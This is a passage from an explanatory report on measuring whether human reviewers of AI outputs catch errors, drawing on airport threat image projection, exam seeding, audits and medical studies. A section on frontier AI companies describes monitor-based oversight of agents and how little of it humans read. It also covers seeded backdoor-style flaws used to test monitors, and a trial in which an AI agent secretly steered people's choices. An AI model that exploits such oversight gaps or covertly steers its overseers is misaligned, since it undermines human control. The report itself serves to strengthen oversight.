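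An organisation can work out the catch rate indirectly if it knows the AI's error rate from separate testing and rechecks its overrides to count the errors reviewers caught. It needs the error rate because the catch rate depends on the total number of errors: 24 caught errors are 60% of 40 but 80% of 30. The separate tests would have to use outputs like those that reach the reviewers, so an old test result from the AI vendor isn't enough. Estimating a 4% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,500 outputs with reference answers.

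A steady override count can be just as misleading. In the last row of the table, the AI system makes 50% more errors and reviewers catch just over half of all its errors. Overrides remain at 51 a week, while missed errors rise from 8 to 28.

### When faster approval is justified

A rising approval rate may still be what an organisation wants. If an AI system becomes more reliable, a reviewer who keeps overriding at the old rate must be rejecting more correct outputs. As errors become rarer, reviewers also need stronger evidence before overriding if they are to minimise the total harm from wrong overrides and missed errors. Checking everything with equal care takes time away from the cases where an error is likely or would be serious.

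Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, moved from approving every step to stepping in when needed. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

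If that reading is right, counting only manual approvals would make a new style of oversight look like neglect. But Anthropic sells the product, and the figures include no catch rate. People who no longer approve each step can intervene only by interrupting, so the change of setting would itself lead to some increase in interruptions. Many interruptions also had little to do with errors, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stayed for 750 sessions were presumably more satisfied than those who left. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarised the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

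The company study by He and colleagues covers a whole organisation over 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the company had nearly reached the target, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved without comment. The shares of changes that engineers later reversed or had to fix stayed flat, even though the review pattern would look like a clear case of rubber-stamping on a dashboard.

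This is the best evidence here that the measures in review logs can worsen without a visible loss of quality. It does not establish that human reviewers still caught as many errors, because automated review spread quickly in the same months and may have caught errors that people no longer caught. Reversals also include only the faults that somebody noticed. The number of changes doubled, so a flat reversal rate means twice as many faulty changes.

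The AIDev data offer less support for the idea that reviewers' trust was fully earned. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests from the more popular projects in the collection for 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for human changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Yet by June 2025, reviewers in the overlapping AIDev data were approving agents' code more readily than human code. Only about 4% of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed fix, however, and the comparison doesn't show whether agents were improving over those months.

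Reviewers' own experience can also mislead them, because they learn about the AI system's errors mainly by catching them. If the catch rate of the team in the running example falls from 80% to 60%, the team catches 24 errors in 1,000 outputs instead of 32, even though the AI system has not changed. To the reviewers, the system appears to make a quarter fewer mistakes, so they may trust it more when they are actually missing more of its errors.

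Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this kind of work causes "approval fatigue", in which reviewers who are repeatedly asked for permission pay less and less attention to the prompts they approve. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research, so it supports the mechanism more than any particular rate of decline. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) note in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* that cyber defence operators who see mostly false alarms reasonably conclude that the display is noise, which is catastrophic when a real intrusion appears. Likewise, a reviewer can have good reason from experience to trust a system and still miss the rare case they are employed to catch.

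Reliance on AI recommendations does not always grow over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky first adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool and then drifted back to their earlier habits. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers said they were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones without further explanation, even when both had passed automated tests. The order and wording of the questions probably inflated the difference, and stated preferences are weak evidence of how developers act when they have many pull requests to review.

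### Which patterns justify a closer test

Logs are most useful for comparisons where the AI error rate is the same on both sides. If software assigns cases at random, all reviewers face roughly the same share of errors, so a lasting gap between them must come from the reviewers themselves. Telling such a gap from chance takes time. In the running example, each of the five reviewers would make about 123 overrides in 12 weeks. A reviewer whose catch rate had fallen to 60% would make about 104, and chance alone moves such a count by about 11 in either direction. A lower count could also mean that the reviewer makes fewer false overrides, so it is a reason to test the reviewer but doesn't prove that they miss more errors.

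The same logic applies within a shift. If cases arrive in random order, the AI system is no more accurate at four o'clock than at nine, so an override rate that repeatedly falls in the afternoon reflects a change in the reviewers. As with the English mammogram readers, they may mostly be making fewer mistaken overrides, but only cases with known answers can show whether this is so.

Active review time is worth following up when it is too short for the task, such as five seconds for a 30-page claim file. Another warning sign is that reviewers stop spending longer on risky cases than on easy ones. A reviewer with well-founded trust in the AI system should still slow down for a large payment or a change to security code, whereas someone who approves by reflex would not. A jump in the approval rate just after a new productivity target or a surge in the queue also warrants a test, particularly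 if the AI system and the mix of cases have not changed.

Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of consecutive approvals. The length that triggers a flag has to depend on the normal override rate. A reviewer who handles 200 outputs a week and overrides at a normal rate of 5% will produce a run of 50 approvals every week or two. A run of 100 would occur about once every four or five months, so it is a more sensible trigger.

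Other patterns are too ambiguous on their own to justify testing the reviewers. A drop in overrides after an update to the AI system may mean that the system improved as intended, and a drop after a change in routing may mean that reviewers now get easier cases. A longer queue time reflects staffing. Comments per line should fall when the volume of code grows faster than the number of reviewers, and the four wording measures showed no trend even while approvals rose. Bodkin and colleagues propose several such measures for AI laboratories but treat them only as hints about where to investigate, and they note that stable values are not evidence of good understanding.

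Logs are even weaker at identifying individual bad approvals. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared four signals available when an agent's change was merged and found almost no overall difference between changes that later needed a fix and the rest. The only useful signal was the number of commits (separately saved steps). Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix. It is therefore reasonable to check long, much-revised changes first. Testing is still needed when the logs show nothing unusual, because overrides can stay at 51 a week while the number of missed errors more than triples.

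## Tests with planted cases

Review logs lack correct answers to check decisions against, so an organisation places cases with known answers in the review stream. When a reviewer approves a planted error, the organisation records a miss that would otherwise have gone undetected.

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea of planted cases to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Airports and exam boards now use planted cases routinely, but their staff inspect bags and mark exam answers, so their experience applies to AI review only by analogy.

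### From a known error to a score

A good planted case starts with an error that the AI system made. An insurer might take a claim on which the model proposed paying for damage that the policy excludes, keep the file and the wrong proposal, and have two senior handlers agree on the correct payment. Exam boards use a similar method. Senior examiners select real student answers, agree a definitive mark for each and set a tolerance around it, according to *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) by Ofqual, which regulates exams in England. A tolerance also suits AI outputs that can be nearly right, such as an estimate of repair costs.

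The planted errors should match the real ones in type and difficulty. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong amounts but only 50% of overlooked exclusions. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 70%. But if 80% of the AI system's real errors are wrong amounts and the rest are overlooked exclusions, reviewers catch 82% of real errors. An organisation that knows the real mix can correct for this by weighting the results for each type to match it.

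Software then inserts the planted cases at random times and displays them like any others. It can either attach a wrong output to a live case or insert a complete old case. With a live case, a handler who looks up the customer finds a real, open claim, but somebody must later review the AI's genuine output. Staff can check an old case thoroughly in advance, but a handler who opens the customer's account may notice that the company settled the claim last year.

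A planted error counts as caught if the reviewer corrects or rejects it, preferably for the right reason. A handler who rejects the excluded claim because of a missing signature has not found the error. Planted errors measure only the catch rate, so the organisation also needs to measure the false override rate. It can do this by planting correct outputs, but rechecking overrides often takes less work. The team in the running example makes only about 51 overrides a week, so it can recheck them to find how many of about 960 correct outputs were wrongly overridden.

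Reviewers can get feedback immediately or in a weekly summary. Immediate feedback arrives while they still remember the case, but it shows them how often tests occur. In the experiments on rare targets, most feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Giving feedback only on planted errors avoids this problem.

Finally, the organisation has to stop planted errors from taking effect. The software should hold the decision on a planted case whatever the reviewer decides, so that no payment leaves the insurer, no faulty code enters the product and no false report reaches a patient's record. The organisation should also exclude planted cases from the override statistics and from any data used to retrain the AI system.

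### Fictional guns in real luggage

Threat image projection (TIP) has tested airport screeners this way for more than two decades. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who doesn't respond to a fictional item in time sees a message that they missed it.

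Threat image projection (TIP) records the hit rate, which is the share of fictional threats that screeners catch. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work. Airports also use TIP to make threats less rare and to give screeners feedback that they hardly ever get from real threats, so it is partly a way to improve vigilance as well as measure it.

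Some fictional threats look unrealistic. In interviews, screeners described guns lying on top of small purses, where no attacker would put them. Riz à Porta and colleagues then had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from one European airport. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic because the item was badly placed or aligned, or because the scenario made no sense. They considered 8% unrealistic when the item was in a bag and 65% when it was among loose belongings in a tray.

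Three years later, the same team tested whether the visual flaws make threats easier to find. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), 83 screeners searched these images in a simulated task. They found fictional items more easily when the items lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but not when the items seemed to pass through another object. The team estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. This distortion is small, but the estimate leaves out implausible scenarios such as the gun on the purse.

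A tougher check compares TIP results with covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 1,184 covert tests at one airport. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for fictional ones. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

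TIP therefore seems to rank screeners reasonably well but overstates how many real threats they would find. The same may hold for planted AI errors. An organisation can use its planted-case results to compare reviewers or track trends, but if reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors, it should be wary of telling customers that they catch 80% of all errors.

Planted cases can also reveal declines too short to show up in weekly averages. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study in which TIP data showed that screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high.

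### Why the hit rate needs a companion

In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) found that the rate of alarms with no fictional item present ranged from 0% to 19% across cabin-baggage screeners. Because a screener who raises more alarms will also find more threats, they questioned whether the hit rate alone is a valid measure of ability. For cabin baggage, they proposed setting aside the alarms that found a real threat and calculating a false alarm rate from the rest, a method similar to rechecking overrides.

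Even when both rates are known, the usual measure of ability, d′, can mislead. It assumes that suspicion varies as much for wrong outputs as for correct ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) tested this assumption by asking 31 screeners to raise alarms more readily. Their d′ fell, although only their willingness to raise an alarm had changed. One likely reason is that some prohibited items are harder to detect than others, which makes the suspicion they cause vary more.

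An alternative measure, d_a, allows for unequal spreads:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a rate into its position on the standard bell curve, and s is the spread of suspicion about correct outputs divided by the spread for wrong ones. When s is 1, d_a equals d′. For baggage images, Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting both d′ and d_a with s = 0.5.

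The difference could change a manager's conclusion. Suppose s is also 0.5 for the team in the running example, and its reviewers become more inclined to approve, so that their false override rate falls from 2.0% to 0.4%. Their catch rate falls from 80% to about 71%, and they miss about 12 errors a week instead of 8. Their ability to spot errors hasn't changed, and d_a stays at 2.36, but d′ rises from 2.90 to 3.20. The right value of s for AI outputs is an open question, but AI errors surely vary in difficulty too, so a rise in d′ alone is poor evidence that reviewers have improved.

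### Pre-scored answers in exam marking

Exam boards that use on-screen marking plant seeds, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked, in examiners' work. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) reports that seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work. Examiners generally don't know when a seed will appear, and they mark it without seeing the definitive mark. At the exam board WJEC, examiners mark eight seeds for each question, according to *Marking of examination scripts*.

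The board then compares the two marks. Another exam board, OCR, explains in *Marking* that its software alerts team leaders to any change in an examiner's standard. If the examiner is marking inaccurately, OCR stops them and has their scripts marked again. An insurer could likewise recheck a reviewer's recent approvals after a poor test result, because the result shows that some real errors have probably got through but not which ones. OCR also checks its team leaders and principal examiners, which should make the tests easier for everyone else to accept.

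Exam seeds resemble AI outputs that require judgement more closely than fictional guns do, because senior examiners decide the right mark for an essay, whereas the presence of a gun in a bag image is a matter of fact. *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, an article from Cambridge Assessment, points out that this monitoring rests on an implicit assumption about the principal examiner's marks. If a definitive mark is wrong, an examiner who gives the right one looks inaccurate. When several good reviewers disagree with the same reference answer, the organisation should therefore check the answer before retraining the reviewers.

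Planted cases can also be used to compare consistency across years. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that marking consistency in England neither improved nor deteriorated between 2013 and 2017. That result covers the whole marking system, however, and individual examiners can get worse while the national figure stays stable.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the insurer plants one error for every 50 genuine outputs. Each of its five reviewers handles 200 genuine outputs a week, so each sees four planted errors a week and the team sees 20. The table shows what the insurer would know if reviewers caught exactly 80% of the planted errors.

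| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time for one reviewer | Time for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 25 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 100 weeks | 20 weeks |

The intervals come from Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the usual textbook formula. Planting four times as many errors makes the interval only about half as wide. After 20 planted errors, the insurer can hardly distinguish an excellent reviewer from one who misses 40% of errors.

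When test results have consequences for reviewers, too few planted errors can lead to unfair or missed retraining. Suppose the insurer retrains anyone who catches fewer than 14 of 20 planted errors. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 80% has about a 9% chance of failing through bad luck. If all five reviewers are that good, the chance that at least one fails is about 36%. A reviewer whose true catch rate is only 60% has a 25% chance of passing. With 100 planted errors and the same pass mark of 70%, the 80% reviewer fails less than 1% of the time and the 60% reviewer passes between 2% and 3% of the time.

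Detecting a change takes more cases still, because both the old and the new rates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, the insurer needs about 80 planted errors before the fall and 80 after it. The team would see that many in four weeks, but a single reviewer would need 20 weeks on each side. To detect a fall to 75%, the insurer needs about 1,100 planted errors in each period, or more than a year of the team's work. (Control charts use the results as they arrive, which helps with larger falls but cannot create information that isn't there.)

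These figures assume that the planted errors are a random sample and that one miss doesn't make the next more likely. If all five reviewers see the same 20 cases, the insurer gets 100 responses but has tested the reviewers on only 20 errors. Using the same cases makes it easier to compare reviewers fairly, but a wider variety of cases gives a better estimate of how the team handles errors in general.

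The airport studies reach a similar conclusion by another route. They measure reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. Buser and colleagues cite 0.7 as a minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, for decisions about individuals. A longer test is more reliable. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

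k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The Spearman–Brown formula closely matched the data from 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million fictional threats over four years. Still, the number of fictional threats each screener needed rose over time.

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

In the last half-year, 82% of the screeners saw fewer than 324 fictional threats and none saw 728. The numbers rose because the average hit rate had climbed above 90%. When most screeners find almost all the threats, their scores differ too little to show who is better. The researchers advise airports to replace easy images as the average hit rate approaches 90%.

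Hofer and Schwaninger had seen the same problem twenty years earlier. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners with very high hit rates, the correlation between two sets of results never exceeded 0.58, even with seven months of data. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, who saw harder images, the correlation between results from odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. The hold-baggage system also showed complete stored images, so a given bomb always appeared in the same position in the same bag. Cabin screeners cannot use such images because they can see the real bag.

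An insurance handler who sees four planted errors a week would see about 100 in half a year. Judging by the airport figures, that is barely enough for a first indication. The exact number needed would depend on how much handlers differ from one another, but a disciplinary decision would be hard to justify on such a record alone. A team of five would see more than 500 planted errors in the same period, enough to track the team's average with some confidence.

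### Objections to planted cases

Reviewers may recognise the tests. Screeners told Chiara Bassetti that they sometimes spot fictional items because they look artificial, and a reviewer who hunts for oddities could score well while missing genuine errors. But none of the radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues reported recognising the test, so recognition isn't inevitable. An organisation can measure the problem by giving reviewers a button to flag suspected tests. If they press it as often on genuine cases as on planted ones, they cannot tell the two apart.

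Reviewers who expect tests will probably check all cases more carefully, even if they cannot tell which ones are planted. Customers benefit from that extra care as long as the tests continue. But an organisation that tests for one month a year and treats the result as typical of the other eleven will probably overestimate the quality of its reviews.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and experiments on rare targets suggest that this alone lowers the miss rate. The signal detection formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. With 20 planted errors a week, the team in the running example receives 1,020 outputs, 60 of them wrong, so its AI error rate rises from 4% to about 5.9%. If reviewers adjust their threshold according to the least-cost formula, their catch rate rises from 80% to about 84% and their false override rate from 2.0% to 2.8%. They then miss between 6 and 7 genuine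 errors a week instead of 8, but make about 27 false overrides instead of 19.

Airports welcome this effect because missing a bomb is so much worse than making an unnecessary search. An insurer may find the trade-off less attractive. Either way, an organisation should keep the share of planted errors constant while it tracks a trend. If the insurer doubled the share, the catch rate might rise without any lasting improvement in the reviewers, and a later cut could make it look as if they had got worse.

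Planted cases test only for errors that somebody already knows about. Reviewers might reliably catch the kinds of wrong payments found last year but miss a new kind of mistake, and an update to the AI system can make a whole test set obsolete. Adding errors found through complaints, audits and second reviews reduces this gap, but always with some delay. Covert tests are also limited to problems that their designers thought of, but they cover more of the process. For example, an insurer could submit an invented claim through its normal website, so that the AI system, the routing rule and the reviewer all have to deal with it.

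Reviewers may also come to recognize the planted cases, which makes the catch rate harder to interpret. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the hit rate at the airport they studied had risen because screeners had improved or because screeners had come to know the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Replacing cases faster helps, but the new cases may be harder, which would lower the catch rate even if reviewers worked as well as before. Using old and new cases side by side for a few weeks would show how much of the change in the catch rate comes from the cases.

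Twenty planted errors a week add only 2% to the team's caseload, but someone has to build them, agree on the reference answers and replace cases that have become familiar. Reviewers may also resent planted cases as a trap, particularly if their employer attaches penalties to the score. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners knew that TIP monitored their performance. An employer can be equally open about using planted cases without revealing which ones they are. It can also use early results only to assess the team as a whole, which is sensible anyway because individual scores have larger sampling errors.

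### Seeded flaws at AI companies

Planted cases can test how well the work of AI agents is reviewed. The EDPS and Kasneci and Kasneci suggest such tests for AI oversight in general. In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed them for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies use AI agents for much of their research and rely mainly on other AI systems, called monitors, to check what the agents do.

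*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people review less than 0.01% of this activity. OpenAI's published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' internal coding sessions went to human review. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 session transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those after automated filtering. These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read roughly one in every one to two million. The Anthropic figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and both companies chose what to disclose.

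Pistillo and colleagues propose placing deliberate flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, across all AI agent activity. The companies would then report the share that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues cite two precedents: threat image projection in the United States, and the test samples that American clinical laboratories must process alongside patients' samples without being told the known results. They acknowledge that such tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

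Apollo has seeded failures into agents' sessions to test monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has yet run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. They add that Anthropic has acknowledged it has not extensively tested its automated summaries and human review, and that OpenAI has not yet set standards for how reliable its reviewers should be. Their claim covers only these companies, and planted-case tests may exist for other people who review AI outputs.

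The combined miss rate would be useful to a government that wants to know whether dangerous flaws get through, but it is a poor measure of the reviewers' performance. Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws, the monitors and filters pass 900 of them to people, and the people catch 80%. The company catches 720 flaws and misses 280. The number caught would fall to 540 if the reviewers' catch rate dropped to 60%, or if it stayed at 80% but the monitors and filters passed on only 675 flaws. The company has to record the result at each stage to tell which happened. It also needs a rule for flaws that a monitor flags and a filter then discards, since they have been identified but no person will act on them.

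Few seeded flaws would reach a person. Anthropic's reviewers see about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at that rate the monitors would have to flag 200,000 seeded flaws to give the reviewers 100. Serious flaws should pass the filters more often, but a company that wants to measure its reviewers would do better to put some flaws directly in their queue. Even then, adding five a week to a queue of 50 would take 20 weeks to produce 100 results for all the reviewers together, and by then the company may have replaced the agents and the monitors.

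Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flawed recommendations among the decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, and measuring how often people override those recommendations. As a reason for concern, they cite a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That figure is not a miss rate, because the favoured option was not necessarily wrong and people might often have chosen it anyway. The proposal would also be very hard to carry out on a large enough sample, because companies make few such decisions. A committee that makes 20 a year could not receive 100 flawed recommendations without spending most of its time on tests. A company would probably have to run the tests as separate exercises, and the committee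 would then know it was being tested.

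## Second reviews, audits and later outcomes

Planted cases test only for errors that somebody already knows about, so an organisation also needs to score reviewers on real cases. Real cases don't come with a reference answer, so the organisation has to obtain one. A second reviewer can decide the case again, an expert can audit a sample of past decisions, or the organisation can wait to see which decisions lead to problems.

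### A second reviewer who cannot see the first decision

If the insurer sends a claim to a second handler who can see that a colleague has approved it, that approval becomes a reason to approve it too, and the second opinion adds little. Knowing the AI system's answer can have the same effect. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of mammogram readers in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

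In the strictest design, the second handler works out the payment from the insurance claim file alone, without seeing the first decision or the AI output. This takes longer than checking a proposed figure. A faster design hides only the first handler's decision, but then both handlers face the same temptation to defer to the AI. In either design, the second review should look like any other case in the queue, and the insurer should decide beforehand who settles disagreements.

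The simplest summary of the results is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which both reviewers make the same decision. Suppose both handlers catch 80% of errors, wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, and make their mistakes independently of each other. If both review all 1,000 outputs in a week, they will agree on about 95% of them. Most of that agreement is cheap, because two people who each rejected 5% of outputs at random would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

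κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two handlers it is (0.950 − 0.903) ÷ (1 − 0.903), or about 0.48.

Kappa can help identify a lazy reviewer whose percentage agreement is high. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example in which two AI models grade 100 AI-written medical notes, five of them unsafe. One model passes every note, including the five unsafe ones. The other rejects all five unsafe notes but also five safe ones. Each model agrees with the clinicians on 95 notes, but kappa is 0 for the first and 0.64 for the second.

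Kappa is less reliable as a measure of change over time. If the AI error rate in the running example fell from 4% to 2% and both handlers worked as before, kappa would drop from 0.48 to 0.35. This is because the handlers mostly agree on genuine errors, which would make up a smaller share of their overrides.

Neither statistic shows whether the reviewers are right. Two handlers could trust the AI system so much that they reject only the 8 most glaring of the 40 errors and approve everything else. They would agree on all 1,000 outputs, giving a perfect kappa of 1, but miss 32 errors. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if the reviewers would make different mistakes. Handlers who have the same training and targets and see the same AI output may well make the same ones.

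The insurer can also use second reviews to estimate the catch rate. It has an expert confirm the errors that the second handler found, then calculates what share of them the first handler also caught. With the two independent handlers, the second finds 32 errors and the first caught about 26 of those, so the estimate is about 80%, which is correct. With the two deferential handlers, the second finds 8 errors and the first caught all 8, so the estimate is 100%, although the true catch rate is 20%. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of agreements as well as the disagreements, since both sides may have made the same error. Their advice is about comparing clinicians with AI models, but the reasoning also applies to two human reviewers.

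Some disagreements between reviewers have no right answer. As Abou Mrad and colleagues point out, whether a medical note kept the instruction to seek emergency care is a matter of fact, but clinicians can reasonably differ over whether a note is complete enough. They cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement. If an organisation scored its reviewers against one of these urologists, the scores would depend on which one it chose.

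### Auditing approvals as well as overrides

In an audit, an expert with more time re-examines decisions that a reviewer has already made. Rechecking only the overrides does not reveal errors the reviewer missed, though overrides are tempting to audit because there are few of them and people dispute them. As in the earlier comparison of override counts, two teams could each make 51 overrides, 32 of them right, while one missed 8 errors (a catch rate of 80%) and the other missed 48 (40%).

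A random sample of approvals can reveal the difference, but the sample has to be large. If an expert rechecks 200 of the better team's approvals, the sample will contain fewer than two misses on average and has an 18% chance of containing none. Finding none would still be compatible with errors in up to about 1.5% of approvals, or 14 a week. The auditor should also recheck some overrides, without knowing which cases were approved and which were overridden, for the same reason that a second reviewer should not see the first decision.

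Many organisations prefer to focus their audits on risky cases, which is sensible if they correct for it afterwards. Suppose that over ten weeks the team approves 9,490 outputs, including 1,490 large or unusual claims. The insurer audits half of these claims and one in 20 of the other outputs. It must then weight each miss it finds by one divided by the chance of that case being audited, so a miss counts as two among the large or unusual claims and as 20 among the rest.

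| Approvals | Number | Audited | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1,490 | 745 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Other | 8,000 | 400 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 9,490 | 1,145 | 31 | | 80 |

The team correctly overrode 320 outputs in the same ten weeks, so its catch rate is 320 out of 400, or 80%. Without the weights, the insurer would apply the rate of 31 misses in 1,145 audits to all 9,490 approvals and conclude that the team had missed 257 errors and had a catch rate of 55%.

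The weights also make the estimate fragile, because a quarter of the estimated misses come from a single claim. If the auditors had happened to find no misses among the ordinary approvals, the estimated catch rate would be 84%, and if they had found three, it would be 73%. A random audit of the same size would have found only about 10 misses instead of 31, but its estimate of the total would be almost as precise, with a typical error of 24 misses compared with 21 for the audit that targeted risky cases. So the main benefit of auditing risky cases more heavily is that the insurer finds and corrects more errors. If auditors never look at ordinary approvals, no weighting can show how many misses are among them. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise analysing targeted high-risk samples separately from random ones, which at least prevents anyone from mistaking a targeted sample for a random one.

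### Waiting for the outcome

Some errors that reviewers miss come to light later, when a software defect crashes a product, a claimant appeals, or a patient whose scan seemed clear develops the disease. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies track the share of AI-generated research outputs, such as code and experimental analyses, that have defects, broken down by how much oversight the outputs received. They expect this to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies, because someone has to tag outputs and trace defects back to them. If a company reviews its riskiest code most closely, that code may have the most defects even though the review helps, so the breakdown needs careful interpretation.

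Outcomes take time to arrive, so recent work looks better than it was. Suppose half of the 8 weekly misses in the running example are eventually reported. Of those, a quarter are reported within 4 weeks of the decision, half within 8, three quarters within 12 and all within 26. The table shows what the insurer knows today about decisions from different weeks. The last column is for a case where the team's catch rate fell from 80% to 60% eight weeks ago, which doubled its misses.

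| When the team made the decisions | Share of reports received | Known misses, steady team | Known misses, declining team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks ago | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 12 weeks ago | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| 8 weeks ago | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 4 weeks ago | 25% | 1 | 2 |
| This week | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The steady team appears to be improving towards a perfect record. The declining team has no week that looks worse than the week half a year ago, and its latest weeks look better. The insurer can avoid this error by comparing decisions at the same age. Eight weeks after the decisions, a normal week has 2 known misses and the first week of the decline has 4. With counts this small, the insurer would still need several such weeks to rule out chance. It could also divide the known misses by the share of reports it expects to have received, but the estimate will be wrong if the delay changes, for instance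 because the complaints department has a backlog.

Some misses never come to light, however long an organisation waits. Claimants who receive too little may appeal, but those who receive too much have no reason to, so a handler who approves overpayments will look accurate if judged by appeals. Overrides also hide outcomes, because once an engineer rejects a code change, nobody learns whether it would have failed in use. Some outcomes become known only after the organisation has deleted the records it would need to interpret them. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the follow-up of the English mammogram readers counted cancers found up to three years after screening.

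### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after its introduction

Outcomes from routine care also provide the best-known evidence that AI assistance can erode professional skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen, and it was switched on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies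 after the introduction. The 19 doctors had 28 years of experience on average.

| | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who regularly use AI come to rely on it, which makes them less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. They add that trials comparing doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit. AI seems to raise the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the same doctors had a higher rate before AI was introduced.

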